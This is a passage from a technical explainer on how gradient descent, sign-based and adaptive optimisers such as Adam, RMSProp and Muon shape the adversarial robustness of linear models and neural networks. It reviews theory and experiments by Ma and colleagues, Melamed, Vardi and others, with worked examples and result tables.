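For about 111 steps, signGD moves only the weight on the low frequency. By then A has shrunk to the size of B, and the other two weights start to move as well. This second phase lasts about 530 steps, until the low-frequency weight reaches 5 and begins to oscillate around it. During this phase, the high-frequency weight moves by about 0.008 per step, to roughly −4.3. The sign of A then alternates, so the high-frequency weight goes up and down by one step and stays near −4.3. The middle weight reaches its true value about 180 steps later.

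| Steps of signGD | Low | Middle | High (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| about 111 | 1.9 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| about 640 | 5.0 | 7.5 | −4.3 |
| about 820 | 5.0 | 10.0 | −4.3 |

GD leaves the third weight at 0.02. With the same step size, it is far slower and needs about 184,000 steps to bring the middle weight within 1 per cent of its true value. But this comparison of speed is unfair because GD would remain stable here with steps thousands of times larger.

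Both solutions have a standard risk of practically zero. The squared weight norm is 125 for GD and about 143 for signGD, so signGD has an adversarial risk about 1.15 times as high. The general formula that Ma and colleagues derive for this case is

ratio ≈ 1 + C·w1*² / (w0*² + w1*²),

where w0* and w1* are the true weights on the low and middle frequencies and C is between ¾ and 3 times (σ1²/σ0²)². That predicts a ratio between 1.04 and 1.15, and the measured ratio was 1.146. The lower end of the range would require A and B to be exactly equal in size at every step that moves the third weight, which practically never happens. The formula's real prediction is therefore the upper end, and the measurement agrees with it.

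The worst perturbation changes the signGD model's output by only about 7 per cent more than the GD model's. Other true weights would not make this gap much larger, because every step that moves the high-frequency weight by 0.82η also moves the low and middle weights by 0.58η and 1.41η towards their true values. If training starts at zero and takes small steps, the ratio therefore cannot exceed 9/7, or about 1.29, in this three-pixel problem. A smaller step size does not widen the gap either, since signGD then takes more steps and ends in the same place.

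Ma and colleagues state that the GD solution is always more robust, but this depends on the weights starting near zero. In the example, signGD moves the third weight by −4.3 whatever its starting value. If that weight started at 4.3, signGD would bring it close to zero, while GD would leave it at 4.3.

Ma and colleagues also include Adam and RMSProp in their experiment. Adam's errors on the low and middle frequencies closely follow those of signGD, and its error on the high frequency grows until the low-frequency weight starts to oscillate. Both adaptive methods end with a higher adversarial risk than GD. They do not give a formula for more than three inputs, because the signs depend on all the errors at once.

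### Larger gaps with more inputs

The gap can be much larger in other problems. Suppose the target is x1, and the model's inputs are x1 and 100 copies of it, each scaled to one hundredth of its size. Starting from zero weights, GD puts a weight of about 0.99 on x1 and about 0.01 on each copy, while signGD puts a weight of 0.5 on all 101 inputs. Both models fit perfectly, but their squared weight norms are 0.99 and 25.25, so the adversarial risk under an ℓ2 limit is about 25 times as high for signGD.

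*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version for least-squares problems. The proof uses a vector with one entry per input, which is the sign of the sum of that input's value times the target over all training examples. If some multiple of this vector fits the training data exactly, then Adam, RMSProp and the related method AdaGrad all converge to that multiple when started at zero. The slopes stay in fixed proportions throughout training, and the rescaling cancels those proportions, so every weight that moves ends up the same size. GD and SGD converge to the minimum-norm solution instead.

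They use this to build a classification problem with labels of +1 and −1 and more positive examples than negative ones. The first input is the label itself, and the next two are always 1. Each example also has private inputs that are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. A positive example has one private input and a negative example has five. Only the first input is useful for classifying new examples.

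Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, calculates how large a perturbation each solution withstands. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of positive and negative training examples. The adaptive solution puts equal weight on 3 + n₊ + 5n₋ inputs. For a new example that it classifies correctly, it withstands

- an ℓ∞ change of up to 3/(3 + n₊ + 5n₋)
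- an ℓ2 change of up to 3/√(3 + n₊ + 5n₋)

Khoury's printed ℓ2 formula differs because its derivation miscounts the private inputs of the negative examples, but it shrinks at the same rate. The adaptive solution's limits for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes both go to zero as the training set grows, because each new example adds more inputs that carry weight. The minimum-norm solution's limits approach ¼ for ℓ∞ changes and 1 for ℓ2 changes. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, the adaptive solution withstands an ℓ2 change of about 0.18 on a positive example, and the minimum-norm solution withstands about 1.01.

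However, the construction is a poor example of equally accurate models. The adaptive solution gives each of the two constant inputs as much weight as the label, so it classifies every unseen example as positive. If 60 per cent of new examples are positive, it is right 60 per cent of the time, while the minimum-norm solution is always right.

Dropping the two constant inputs and giving every example exactly one private input removes this flaw. With n training examples, the adaptive solution then puts a weight of ½ on the label and ±½ on each private input, and it classifies every new example correctly. It withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1/√(n + 1), compared with √(n/(n + 1)) for the minimum-norm solution. For n = 100, these limits are about 0.1 and 0.995. The two classifiers have the same accuracy on clean data, but their squared losses differ because the adaptive model's outputs on new examples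 are ±½ instead of ±1.

Khoury expected the adaptive solution to do well against ℓ∞ perturbations because its largest weight is small, but found the opposite. The effect of an ℓ∞ attack on the output scales with the dual norm, which is the sum of the absolute weights. The best classifier in Khoury's problem puts a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the rest, and it withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 1. Gradient descent started at zero cannot reach this classifier, however much data it has, because the classifier is not a weighted sum of training inputs.

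Coordinate descent can reach this solution. At each step, it changes only the weight for which the loss has the steepest slope. In Khoury's problem, that is always the weight on the label, and every training example fits once that weight reaches 1.

### Separable classification

Faghri and colleagues show that this match between algorithm and perturbation holds generally for linear classifiers trained on data that a linear boundary can separate. Their result assumes a loss that falls exponentially as the output moves further to the correct side of the boundary. GD, signGD and coordinate descent are all versions of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, but each measures that length differently.

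| Algorithm | Norm for the length of a step | Perturbation limit for which the result is most robust |
|---|---|---|
| GD | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| SignGD | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |

The proof combines two earlier results. Gunasekar and colleagues had shown that steepest descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest output on any training example, counted as positive if correct and negative if not, divided by the size of the weights in the same norm that measures the steps. A textbook result by Ben-Tal and colleagues shows that this boundary withstands the largest perturbation, measured in the dual norm, without misclassifying any training example. For signGD, the proof also requires the steps to get shorter as the slopes shrink.

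In experiments on synthetic data, Faghri and colleagues found that each algorithm reached the most robust classifier for its own perturbation limit. The differences between the algorithms grew with the number of inputs per training example.

This differs from the regression results, in which GD keeps its irrelevant starting weights forever and signGD adds new ones, partly because the losses differ. The squared loss has its minimum at finite weights, so training stops there with whatever irrelevant weights remain. The exponential loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the relevant weights grow without limit. GD still leaves an irrelevant weight at its starting value, but that value becomes a shrinking share of the weight vector. A classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weights, so the starting weights eventually stop mattering.

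This can take a long time. With a single relevant input equal to the label, its weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps add only about 2.3. A model trained briefly from large starting weights may therefore still be sensitive to irrelevant inputs.

The difference also depends on the choice of perturbation. Ma and colleagues compare solutions under an ℓ2 limit, which favours GD, but SignGD is best under an ℓ1 limit. The three-pixel regression example shows the same reversal when we convert the final weights back to pixels. The table gives the largest change in output when ε = 1.

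| Limit on the change in pixels | GD | SignGD |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | **11.2** | 12.0 |
| ℓ∞ | **17.0** | 20.5 |
| ℓ1 | 10.0 | **8.2** |

SignGD does better than GD under the ℓ1 limit, but it does not find the best minimiser for that limit. A weight of about −5.8 on the high frequency, instead of −4.3, would reduce the largest change to 7.6. This is consistent with Gunasekar and colleagues' result that, for the squared loss, steepest descent in a general norm need not reach the minimiser closest to the start in that norm, even with infinitely small steps. The three algorithms reach the best minimisers for their respective limits in the example where x2 is half of x1, but this is specific to that example, and for regression only GD has a simple rule for which minimiser it reaches.

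### Adam and Muon

Researchers have recently studied whether the rule for signGD also holds for Adam as developers use it, and in separable classification it often does. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) covers linear classifiers with several classes, and its proof for Adam closely follows the one for signGD. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), earlier analyses found that Adam favours a large margin in the ℓ∞ norm, but only when every step uses the whole training set.

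That paper studies Adam with one example per step and finds that the outcome can change. On some constructed datasets, this version converges to the boundary with the largest ℓ2 margin, as GD does, and on others to the one with the largest ℓ∞ margin. In general, the data determine the norm in which the margin is maximized. Signum, which is signGD with momentum, reaches the largest ℓ∞ margin for any batch size. SignGD may therefore be a less accurate model of Adam when batches are small.

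Adam's stability constant, a small number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, also affects which solution it reaches. Late in the training of a classifier, the slopes can become much smaller than this constant. Adam then divides every slope by nearly the same number, so its steps become proportional to the slopes, as in GD.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It averages recent slopes into a matrix, then adjusts that matrix so that it stretches inputs equally in all the directions it acts on. This resembles taking signs, but it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. In linear regression with several outputs, the slope matrix has no component along an irrelevant combination of inputs, and Muon's adjustment, if exact, does not create one. Muon then leaves irrelevant weights unchanged, as GD does, even when the data mix the frequencies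 across pixels. With a single output, Muon is GD with momentum and steps of fixed length.

In separable classification, Muon prefers solutions with a large margin in the spectral norm, according to earlier work described in *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026). The spectral norm is the most that a weight matrix can stretch any input. The paper examines when Muon loses this preference. The alternative in its title, the Frobenius norm, is the ℓ2 norm of all the entries of the matrix, and GD favours it.

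*From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) cautions that results of this kind do not by themselves show that one optimiser generalises better than another. The same is true of robustness. If Adam maximises the ℓ∞ margin of a linear classifier, the classifier is most robust to input changes of limited ℓ1 norm, but we can infer little from this about its response to noise spread over every pixel.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. With a decaying step size, Adam without its stability constant again favours a large ℓ∞ margin, and Muon favours a large margin based on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The guarantee is weaker than for linear models because training may approach a point that satisfies the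 conditions for a maximum but does not have the largest margin. These norms also measure all the layers' weights together, so the dual norm no longer directly gives the size of perturbation that the network withstands.

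## What carries over to neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear step between them. The most common such step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With d inputs and m hidden neurons, a two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σ ai·max(0, wi·x),

where wi is the weight vector of neuron i and ai is that neuron's weight in the output. A neuron is active for an input if wi·x is positive.

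The network's sensitivity to each input feature isn't fixed, because neurons switch on and off as the input changes. But its first step is still a weighted sum, so part of the linear argument still holds. On any training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer neuron's weights wi is a multiple of the input x. As in linear regression, GD and SGD therefore leave these weights at their starting values in any direction where every training input has a zero component.

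Later layers affect only the number that multiplies x, so the same holds for deeper networks if every neuron in the first layer has its own weight for every input. Convolutional networks differ because they apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. A combination of those weights stays fixed only if no patch has a component along it, and natural images vary at least a little in every direction of a three-by-three-pixel patch.

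### Sensitivity in unused directions

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) work out the consequences for a two-layer network. They assume that the data lie in a flat subspace that leaves g of the d directions unused, but set no limit on the number of examples or their arrangement within it. The first-layer weights are initially Gaussian with variance 1/d, and the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m during training.

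For a network, the gradient of the output with respect to the input plays the part that the weight vector plays in a linear model. It is the sum of ai·wi over the active neurons. In the unused directions, this is a sum of k random starting vectors, where k is the number of active neurons, and its squared length is on average kg/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least

√(kg/(2md))

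with probability at least 1 − e^(−g/16). A linear model with starting weights of the same variance would keep stray weights of length about √(g/d), so the network's typical sensitivity is lower only by a factor of √(k/m).

The result depends on the fraction of directions that the data leave unused. If the data occupy 32 of 784 dimensions and half the neurons are active, the gradient in the unused directions has a typical length of 0.69. An image has length 28 if each of its 784 inputs is about 1 in size, so the output needs an average slope of only 0.07 to go from −1 to +1 between two images that far apart. The network's sensitivity to changes that carry no information is therefore about ten times the sensitivity needed to separate the classes.

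A large gradient does not guarantee that a small change will flip the prediction, because neurons may switch on or off as the input changes. To prove that such a change exists, Melamed and colleagues construct one direction from the unused parts of the starting weights. They add these parts for neurons that push the output towards the other class and subtract them for neurons that push it towards the current class. Moving the input in this direction raises the weighted sum of each opposing neuron by an amount proportional to g/d, the squared length of its own unused part. The other neurons add random interference proportional to √(gm)/d, which is smaller than g/d if g is much larger than m. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, although the distance needed varies.

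This second theorem requires g to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). With 784 inputs, that allows at most three hidden neurons, and a network of 100 neurons would need more than 60,000 unused directions. With three neurons, one of them active and opposing, the guaranteed distance is about 35 times the size of the output, so even an output of 1 allows a change longer than the image. Melamed and colleagues call the condition on g a technical limitation of their proof, and the gradient theorem does not require it.

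Their experiments go beyond these limits. A network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on seven points along a line in a plane, learned a boundary that passed close to the points on either side of the line, and a five-layer network learned a similar one. They then trained three-layer networks on two larger datasets: points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. For 200 random points from each, they measured how far an attack had to move the input to change the prediction.

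After the starting weights of the first layer were shrunk, unrestricted attacks and attacks confined to the unused directions had to move further. Attacks confined to the data subspace needed almost the same distance as before. This is the pattern to expect if leftover starting weights cause the sensitivity.

The theorem's assumption holds exactly for the projected digits but only roughly for real data. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 directions hold 95 per cent of the variance in MNIST, and that 216 of 3,072 do in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The other directions still hold some variance, so gradient descent does change the corresponding weights, though slowly. If data lie on a curved surface, there may be no direction that is unused everywhere, and Melamed and colleagues leave that case open.

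### Leftover weights in text classifiers

*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) applies the theory to explaining predictions. A common method ranks words by the size of their gradients, but this can pick out words that the network is sensitive to for no good reason. If the unused part of the gradient comes from random starting weights, it should differ between two networks trained from different starts. Melamed and Caruana argue that the cosine similarity between the two unused parts, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is at most of the order of 1/√g.

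Their film-review classifier has 32,000 inputs (500 words with 64 numbers each), and about 6,000 directions account for nearly all the variance. That leaves g ≈ 26,000 unused directions, so 1/√g is about 0.006. They therefore train several networks, discard words with very large gradients, and keep the words on which the networks' gradients agree most. For one negative review, the plain gradient method highlighted neutral words, while theirs highlighted phrases such as "poor story". In a malicious PowerShell script, their method highlighted commands that decode and run downloaded content, while the plain method highlighted routine network settings.

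These individual examples do not measure robustness. An attacker can replace words but cannot move a text in an arbitrary direction, so a large unused gradient is less directly exploitable in text than in images. Some of the unused directions also come from padding short reviews to 500 words.

### Whether longer training removes the sensitivity

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the sensitivity found by Melamed and colleagues would disappear if training ran to convergence. The leftover share of the weight vector would then shrink to zero, as it does very slowly in linear classification. Haldar and colleagues accept that leftover weights matter in practice because all training is finite.

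Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove that a similar leftover fades just as slowly in a very small ReLU network. It has two neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1, so the most robust boundary is at 0. Once each neuron responds to only one of the points, the boundary is at

(b2 − b1)/(w1 − w2),

where b1 and b2 are constants that the neurons add to their weighted sums. The numerator approaches a value fixed by the starting weights, and the denominator grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The boundary therefore approaches 0 at a rate of 1/ln(t) for almost every start.

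In about 10 per cent of Smorodinsky and colleagues' successful runs, the numerator settled at 1 or more. To bring the boundary within 0.01 of the best position, such a run would need a denominator of about 100, which would take more than 10^40 steps at the step size they used. They call this rate prohibitively slow, but it makes little practical difference here, because with a numerator of 1 the boundary is already within 0.1 of the best position after a million steps. Leftover weights could do more damage in a network with thousands of unused directions, where they are much larger in total.

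Haldar and colleagues also describe a source of sensitivity that remains after training has converged. In their model, the data form clusters, each with a single label, and the useful signal occupies only a few dimensions. Each cluster also has a small random shift that extends into the remaining dimensions. A trained network puts weight on these shifts, and an attacker can exploit that weight. As the number of extra dimensions grows, the ℓ2 change needed to fool the network falls and then levels off, while the ℓ∞ change needed goes to zero.

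In this model, all members of a cluster, including new ones, have the same shift in the extra dimensions. The network uses this shift as a faint but real signal of the label, so the extra dimensions are not strictly irrelevant inputs.

In simulations with 100 signal dimensions, smaller starting weights and a penalty on the weights helped only slightly, which suggests that leftover starting weights were not the main cause. Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST images and found that smaller changes then fooled the network. This supports a link between the number of inputs and sensitivity, but not their proposed mechanism, because every image had the same border, so the added pixels could not identify a cluster.

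Their last experiment used photographs of dogs and churches at three resolutions. Going from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels raised the number of inputs from 12,288 to 307,200, while the estimated number of dimensions that the images occupy locally hardly changed (by one method, it rose from about 21 to 23). All the networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. However, the experiment used Adam to train the networks, and the theory covers only gradient descent.

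### Robust networks that training does not find

A network can be sensitive without leftover weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, had already shown that the implicit bias of gradient descent can favour sensitive networks. They build on an earlier theorem about gradient flow, gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a two-layer ReLU network trained with the logistic loss classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow drives the direction of its weights towards a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the size of the weights while giving every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side.

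In a linear model, small weights mean low sensitivity, but in a network they can mean high sensitivity. For example, a training set might contain 300 examples in 900 dimensions, all perpendicular to one another and of length 30, with half in each class. A robust network can assign one neuron to each example and use a negative constant to keep that neuron inactive on the others. Flipping a prediction then takes a change of about 7.5 or more. Another network, with smaller weights overall, can use two neurons, one for each class, whose weight vectors are proportional to the sum of that class's examples. It also outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every example, but a change of about 1.7 flips its prediction.

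If we balance the two layers to make the weights as small as possible, the squared norm of all the parameters is about 600 for the robust network and 1.6 for the other. A preference for small weights therefore favours sharing neurons between examples, although an attacker can then affect all of them at once.

Vardi and colleagues prove that every solution satisfying the first-order conditions has this weakness. If the n training examples are nearly perpendicular, have length √d, and include a substantial fraction from each class, a change of length proportional to √(d/n) flips the prediction on any of them. The change is a multiple of the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its label. It lies within the data subspace and depends only on the data, so it works against every network that this kind of training can produce, whatever the width or starting weights. The attack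 of Melamed and colleagues instead depends on the starting weights of one network.

The theorem has two main restrictions. It covers only attacks on training examples, and near-perpendicularity keeps the number of examples below the number of inputs. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, remove both by assuming that the data form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. The training set can then be any size, as long as it covers the clusters. They prove that gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new examples well, but that a change much shorter than the distance between clusters flips its predictions. A two-layer network that resists such changes exists for the same data. *Feature Averaging* (2024), a later paper on similar clustered data, named this tendency and presents it as an implicit bias of gradient descent that makes networks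 less robust.

The result depends on the nonlinear step. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) shows that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version can shift the bias towards robust networks on clustered data. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a neuron raises its positive output to the power p, normalised so that doubling its weights still doubles the output. If it responds equally to K perpendicular clusters, its response to each is K^(p/2) times smaller than that of a neuron of the same size devoted to one cluster. To produce the same responses, a shared neuron therefore needs weights K^(p/2) times as large as those of one single-cluster neuron, while K separate neurons need K times as much in total. Sharing takes less total weight for the ordinary ReLU, where p = 1, but more when p is above 2.

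Smorodinsky and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow with polynomial ReLUs finds networks with certified robustness on clustered data. Like the earlier theorems, it applies to shallow networks trained with infinitely small steps.

Regression networks can remain closer to the linear case. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses networks of one or two neurons trained with the squared loss on very high-dimensional data. Under its conditions, gradient descent ends very close to, but not exactly at, the minimum-norm solution. The gap arises because only the examples that activate a ReLU neuron change its weights, whereas every example contributes in a linear model.

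### The Lipschitz constant and its bound

For a network, the counterpart of a linear model's weight norm is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. For a linear model with one output and the ℓ2 norm, L is exactly ‖w‖.

We can bound L from above one layer at a time. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W stretches the distance between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of W. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its constant is 1. If one layer has constant L1 and the next has L2, a difference of length δ becomes at most L1δ after the first and at most L2L1δ after the second. Repeating this gives

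L ≤ L1·L2·…·Ll

for a network of l layers.

The product can greatly overstate L, because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The product of the constants is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight and note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

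The paper nevertheless uses the product to connect its linear analysis to image classifiers. The table gives the bound for each training method, followed by accuracy averaged over Gaussian noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks. Each number is the mean of three runs.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8; 78.0% | 5.8; 65.6% | 6.2; 63.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 3.8; 78.0% | 8.1; 67.6% | 5.1; 71.3% |
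| CIFAR-10 | 26.8; 63.2% | 28.7; 57.7% | 37.8; 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.4; 55.7% | 41.9; 45.3% | 41.7; 47.6% |
| SVHN | 22.7; 69.1% | 30.5; 65.6% | 28.3; 65.4% |
| Caltech101 | 18.5; 71.4% | 26.2; 55.0% | 45.8; 53.2% |
| Imagenette | 24.0; 67.6% | 28.6; 58.9% | 27.1; 58.0% |

SGD has the lowest bound and the highest accuracy on all seven datasets, as Ma and colleagues expected. Between Adam and RMSProp, the method with the lower bound is more accurate on five datasets but slightly less accurate on SVHN and Imagenette.

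The difference in the bound predicts the difference in accuracy poorly. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound is less than 4 per cent above SGD's, but its accuracy is 10.4 percentage points lower. On SVHN, Adam's bound is 34 per cent higher, but its accuracy is only 3.5 points lower. Across the 14 comparisons of an adaptive method with SGD, the correlation between the logarithm of the ratio of the bounds and the loss of accuracy is about 0.6. Without the RMSProp model on Caltech101, it falls to about 0.35.

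Part of this mismatch could arise because the bound is looser for some networks than for others, but even the exact Lipschitz constant would not determine a classifier's robustness. Doubling the weights and constants of the last layer doubles L, but it also doubles the gaps between class scores, so no prediction changes. Changing the input by an ℓ2 distance of ε can alter the gap between two scores by at most √2·L·ε, so the prediction cannot change if the highest score exceeds every other by more than that. A fair comparison would therefore divide each network's gaps by its Lipschitz constant, but Ma and colleagues compare only the bounds.

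The constant also does not distinguish sensitivity to relevant inputs from sensitivity to irrelevant ones. The minimisers of the linear problem all respond equally strongly to useful patterns, but two networks with equal test accuracy may not. A larger constant could therefore come from a stronger response to useful patterns or to irrelevant inputs.

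## Measurements on trained networks

The networks in the table of Lipschitz bounds come from an experiment in which Ma and colleagues compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp on clean and corrupted test images. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), Caltech101 (objects) and Imagenette (ten classes from the ImageNet photograph collection).

They trained each network three times, for 200 passes through the data. For each optimiser, they tried a wide range of step sizes and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on clean validation images. SGD ran without momentum, and no optimiser used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This set-up isolates the effect of the optimiser but omits several techniques that most developers use.

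The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly, first clean and then with the strongest Gaussian noise tried on each dataset.

| Dataset | Noise variance | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.7; 95.6 | 99.1; 89.3 | 98.9; 90.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.01 | 91.2; 84.3 | 91.0; 78.9 | 91.2; 78.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 90.2; 68.7 | 90.7; 58.5 | 90.5; 61.5 |
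| CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 59.8; 41.3 | 61.1; 24.9 | 60.4; 29.5 |
| SVHN | 0.005 | 96.1; 93.8 | 96.5; 91.5 | 96.4; 91.9 |
| Caltech101 | 0.1 | 70.8; 43.5 | 72.3; 8.6 | 73.8; 33.2 |
| Imagenette | 0.1 | 89.4; 50.2 | 89.8; 17.7 | 89.8; 17.2 |

On five of the datasets, the models trained with the three optimisers differ in clean accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. The exceptions are CIFAR-100, with a spread of 1.3 points, and Caltech101, with 3.0. SGD has the lowest clean accuracy on every dataset except FashionMNIST, so better performance on clean images does not explain its robustness.

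The largest gaps are on Imagenette. Under noise of variance 0.05, accuracy falls from 89.4 to 67.2 per cent with SGD, from 89.8 to 29.1 with Adam, and from 89.8 to 28.3 with RMSProp. The gap is smaller under deliberate attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 1, where accuracy is 44.1 per cent with SGD, 31.5 with Adam and 30.3 with RMSProp.

Ma and colleagues describe SGD as the most robust optimiser on all datasets and against all three types of perturbation (noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks). SGD has the highest accuracy in 59 of their 63 combinations of dataset and perturbation size. Adam and RMSProp both beat it under the weakest noise on MNIST and SVHN, and RMSProp beats it under the weakest noise on Caltech101 and against the smallest ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-100.

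These exceptions are minor. On CIFAR-100, RMSProp beats SGD by 28.9 to 28.5 per cent. The reported accuracies under attack are all multiples of a thirtieth of a percentage point, which suggests that Ma and colleagues attacked at most 1,000 images per run, making this lead about four images. In all four cases, the optimisers that beat SGD also had higher clean accuracy. SGD loses the fewest percentage points from its own clean accuracy in all 63 combinations.

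The direction of the gaps is more informative than their size, because Ma and colleagues chose the perturbation sizes to give similar differences between optimisers on each dataset.

On Caltech101, the networks trained with Adam and RMSProp also differ greatly from each other. Under noise of variance 0.05, Adam's accuracy is 19.9 per cent and RMSProp's is 51.3. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 1, the order reverses, with 44.5 per cent for Adam and 11.3 for RMSProp, so no single number can rank these two networks correctly on both tests. This reversal could not happen between two minimisers of the linear regression problem, where the same weight norm determines both kinds of damage.

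### Changes to the set-up

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and variance during training, and it is common in image classifiers. Ma and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because it affects robustness itself. When they added it on five datasets, SGD usually remained the most robust, but its advantage under noise shrank. On CIFAR-100 with noise of variance 0.007, adding batch normalisation reduced accuracy from 41.3 to 19.2 per cent for SGD, from 24.9 to 18.2 for Adam and from 29.5 to 18.0 for RMSProp. Most of the gap disappeared because the SGD network became much more sensitive, even though its accuracy on clean images rose from 59.8 to 72.2 per cent.

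On Imagenette, SGD with batch normalisation led by about 22 points under noise of variance 0.05, down from 38. However, its clean accuracy was about 2.5 points lower than Adam's and RMSProp's, so these models are less well matched. SGD's advantage against attacks shrank less. With an ℓ2 limit of 1, SGD reached 43.0 per cent accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 24.1 for Adam and 26.1 for RMSProp.

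Adding momentum to SGD had little effect on accuracy under noise. At a noise variance of 0.05, accuracy rose from 67.2 to 68.6 per cent on Imagenette and fell from 57.7 to 55.8 per cent on Caltech101. This is consistent with the linear analysis, in which gradient descent started from zero reaches the same minimum-norm solution with or without momentum.

Ma and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They started from a model that others had trained with Adam and retrained only its final classification layers on Imagenette. Under the strongest noise, accuracy was 91.3 per cent with SGD, 88.6 with Adam and 89.9 with RMSProp. Under attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, none of the three models exceeded 6.2 per cent. We can learn little from this experiment about how an optimiser sets the weights on irrelevant inputs,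 because the layers that process the image were identical in all three models.

On recordings of spoken words, the three optimisers had clean accuracies within a percentage point of one another, but SGD had the highest accuracy under every perturbation. It led Adam by 1 to 1.5 points under noise and by 9 points under the smallest ℓ2 attack. This comparison may be less fair to the adaptive methods, because all three optimisers started from a step size of 0.1, which is 200 to 500 times larger than the step sizes chosen for Adam on images.

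### Two tests with frequencies

The accuracies do not show which parts of the input cause the difference in robustness. Ma and colleagues' explanation requires that images contain frequencies a network does not need, and that the less robust networks are especially sensitive to them. They tested these two claims separately.

For the first test, they converted the training images to frequencies, set some frequencies to zero, and converted the images back. They then trained networks on the filtered images and tested them on unfiltered test images. One version removed the weakest frequencies of each image, so the removed frequencies differed between images. The other removed the highest frequencies from every image. In both versions, test accuracy stayed high even after they had removed more than half of the frequencies.

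When the filter removes the same frequencies from every training image, those frequencies become irrelevant inputs in the strict sense, because they are always zero. The test images still contain them at their natural strength. Accuracy hardly changes, so that strength must be too low for the network's remaining sensitivity to do much harm. The test shows that a network can classify well without any information these frequencies carry about the label, but it does not show that they carry none.

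The second test used networks trained on unfiltered images. Ma and colleagues divided the frequencies of the test images into ten bands, from lowest to highest. They added Gaussian noise to one band at a time and measured how far accuracy fell, averaging over ten random draws of noise for each image. Each band contained the same number of frequencies, so the noise had the same average length in every band.

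Noise in the lowest band affected networks from all three optimisers similarly. In higher bands, the effect on SGD networks soon fell to almost nothing, while networks trained with Adam and RMSProp often remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were highly vulnerable to noise in the sixth to eighth bands.

In a linear model, sensitivity to noise in one group of inputs measures the size of the weights on that group. The results are consistent with the optimisers putting similar weight on the relevant frequencies and different weight on the irrelevant ones. The vulnerable bands on CIFAR-100 also lie in the upper half of the spectrum, roughly the range that networks could do without in the first test. This is the best evidence that irrelevant inputs contribute to the gap between optimisers.

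The match is incomplete, though, because natural images have the least energy in the highest band, so the simplest version of the explanation would predict the greatest difference there, not in the sixth to eighth bands. Ma and colleagues point out that the irrelevant frequencies probably differ between datasets, and do not try to identify them exactly. Filtering the high frequencies out of noisy test images before classifying them would be a more direct test. If the networks trained with Adam then did as well as those trained with SGD, sensitivity to those frequencies would explain the gap.

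### Tuning for robustness instead of accuracy

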